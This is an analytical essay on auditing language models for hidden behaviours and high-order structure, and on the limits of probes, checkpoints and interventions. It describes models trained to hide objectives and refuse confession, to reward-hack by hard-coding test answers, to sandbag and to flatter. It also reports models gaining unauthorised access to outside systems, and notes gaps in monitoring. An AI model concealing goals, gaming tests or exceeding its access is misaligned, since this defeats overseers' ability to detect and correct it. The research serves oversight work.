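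Christiano and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that someone who deliberately obfuscates a circuit can hide a trigger from every efficient defender. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense. Researchers have shown that ordinary training can produce structures such as sparse parities, modular addition and the nonlinear code in small recurrent networks. These are far easier to inspect than an obfuscated circuit, and researchers could read all of them once they knew what form to look for. However, these known examples would not include a structure that nobody could read.

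### What the auditor may lack

The optimistic argument assumes that the auditor has everything the training process had. An auditor may not have the earlier data or inherited weights that made a function learnable, and may not know all the inputs the model uses. Kearns and colleagues give the example of a credit scoring company that buys consumer data. If the company's rule is the XOR of sex and one purchased data field, and the two are independent and evenly split, an auditor who sees only sex and the decisions cannot recover the rule with any amount of computation, because the decisions look like coin flips for both sexes.

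Labels can be missing too. An auditor who can run a model can collect as many outputs as they want, but real outcomes, such as whether a borrower repays a loan, may take years to arrive. Without those outcomes, the auditor can compare acceptance rates but cannot check calibration. A variable inside a network may have no labels until somebody guesses what it represents. The wrong labels can make a linear feature look like an XOR, as they did for the Othello board.

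Computing power limits exhaustive search to low orders. With 1,000 variables, each increase in order multiplies the work by a few hundred for the first few orders, so an auditor with a few thousandths of the developer's computing power could search up to about one order lower. Access to the finished network partly makes up for this, because the network already contains the result of the developer's search. Its first-layer weights may show which inputs are relevant, and the auditor can run it on any inputs they choose.

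Even an auditor with all of this has to ask the right question, which has often been the hardest part of published audits of language models.

### Audits with planted behaviours

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model at Anthropic to exploit flaws in how training scored it and to conceal that it was doing so. Teams of auditors who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The paper also mentions a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. It attributes neither result to high-order structure.

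Auditing exercises with human teams are hard to repeat because the auditors know the answer afterwards, so Sheshadri and colleagues automated the process. They fine-tuned 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess.

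The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model being audited and, in most tests, use one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool. The table gives the overall success rates for some of the tools.

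| Additional tool | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with generated prompts | has the model continue plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | writes the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Petri | supplies conversations recorded by another automated auditor | 30.9% |
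| Honesty steering | adds a vector intended to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful methods, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same methods did no better than chat alone. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and protected the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

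Tools that used the model's activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models given the more effective training against confessing.

Most of these tools, including steering vectors, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, were low-order because they work with fixed directions in the activations. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, could in principle detect nonlinear combinations. It tied with a steering vector as the best tool of this kind, and each did better than chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours, so there is no sign that detecting nonlinear combinations helped.

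The failures that Sheshadri and colleagues describe have simpler explanations. The investigator never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without generated prompts. Honesty steering often made models report faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false leads.

In other cases, the investigator had good evidence but misread it. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The investigator had sparse autoencoder features related to competitive programming, but asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. This was clear in the recorded conversations, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

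In the planted behaviour most like a high-order function, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Chat alone rarely revealed this, and none of the tools that used activations helped. When the investigator used generated prompts to have the model write messages as the user, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confessing. The behaviour needs both a user from Anthropic and a request for feedback, so it is a conjunction, not a parity. It was hard to find because few auditors would think to test a user from Anthropic, but it was easy to confirm once they did.

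These exercises provide little evidence about high-order structure that might arise in ordinary training. The researchers chose behaviours that could be described in one sentence and trained models directly to show them. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activations, so behaviours that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find.

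### Audits of deployed models

An investigation at Anthropic missed an incident because its search was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests in which a configuration error connected Claude models to the open internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found that set while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

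Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that contained them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. A filter for single features worked well here, probably because a model that reaches an outside system usually leaves an address in the transcript. The original failure came from where Anthropic looked, so a higher-order test on the same 141,000 transcripts would not have fixed it.

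Companies also publish overall assessments of the risk from their models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and argues that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The company bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how it trained the current models, and direct assessments of their behaviour.

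The report lists as a limitation that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Of its stated limitations, this is the closest to the problem of high-order structure, because a model that misbehaves only when several conditions hold computes something like a conjunction, and random testing seldom meets all of those conditions at once.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not inspect the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards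 and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment.

Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher level of risk if one existed. Their doubt was about the assessment as a whole, and they did not trace it to any particular kind of structure. A review of a written argument cannot show whether a probe missed a nonlinear feature.

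METR had more access earlier in the year, when it assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It could see raw chains of thought and other non-public information. Chains of thought are useful because they may contain, in plain language, information that a probe would struggle to read.

Chain-of-thought evidence may become less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore putting more effort into monitoring activations directly. As auditors rely more on activations, the blind spots of linear probes will matter more.

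The lack of reported failures due to high-order structure is only weak evidence that such failures are rare. To attribute an audit's failure to high-order structure, someone has to discover the missed behaviour another way and then work out how the model computes it, so structure that every inspection misses goes unreported.

### What a negative result supports

The value of a negative result depends on how likely the test was to detect the structure if it was present. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. In the exercise by Sheshadri and colleagues, the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group of models. At that rate, a clean result lowers the probability to 1.5%. At the average rate of 22.2% for the hardest group, the probability falls only to 8%. If the test cannot detect the structure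 at all, as when a linear probe looks for the XOR of two raw bits, the probability stays at 10%.

Auditors can estimate a test's detection rate by planting known structures and checking how often the test finds them. For high-order structure, they could train copies of a model to rely on a parity of two, three or four known features, then run the same inspection on each copy. The detection rates would probably be higher than for structures that arise in ordinary training, for the reason Sheshadri and colleagues give. But a test that missed the planted parities would provide no assurance about natural ones.

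The next table sets out what an auditor can conclude when each kind of inspection finds nothing.

| Inspection | What a negative result supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations for every group of up to k variables | No parity of k or fewer of these variables has a correlation with the output above the sampling noise | Dependences of higher order, or on variables missing from the list |
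| Linear probe | No weighted sum of this layer's activations tracks the property, as labelled, on data like the test data | Nonlinear codes, features in other layers, and features that are linear under different labels |
| Nonlinear probe | The layer probably contains no relationship of the form the probe can fit, provided the probe finds planted examples with the same amount of data | Relationships of other forms, and weaker ones that need more data |
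| Weights | An input has no effect if all the weights leading from it are zero | Any function of the remaining inputs |
| Checkpoints | The chosen measure did not change noticeably between the saved checkpoints | Structure that the measure does not track, or that the network learned before the first checkpoint or inherited from another model |
| Interventions | If flipping a variable on 300 random inputs never changes the output, its influence is probably below 1%, so the output is not a parity that includes it | Conjunctions that rarely take effect, components with backups, and variables that nobody thought to flip |
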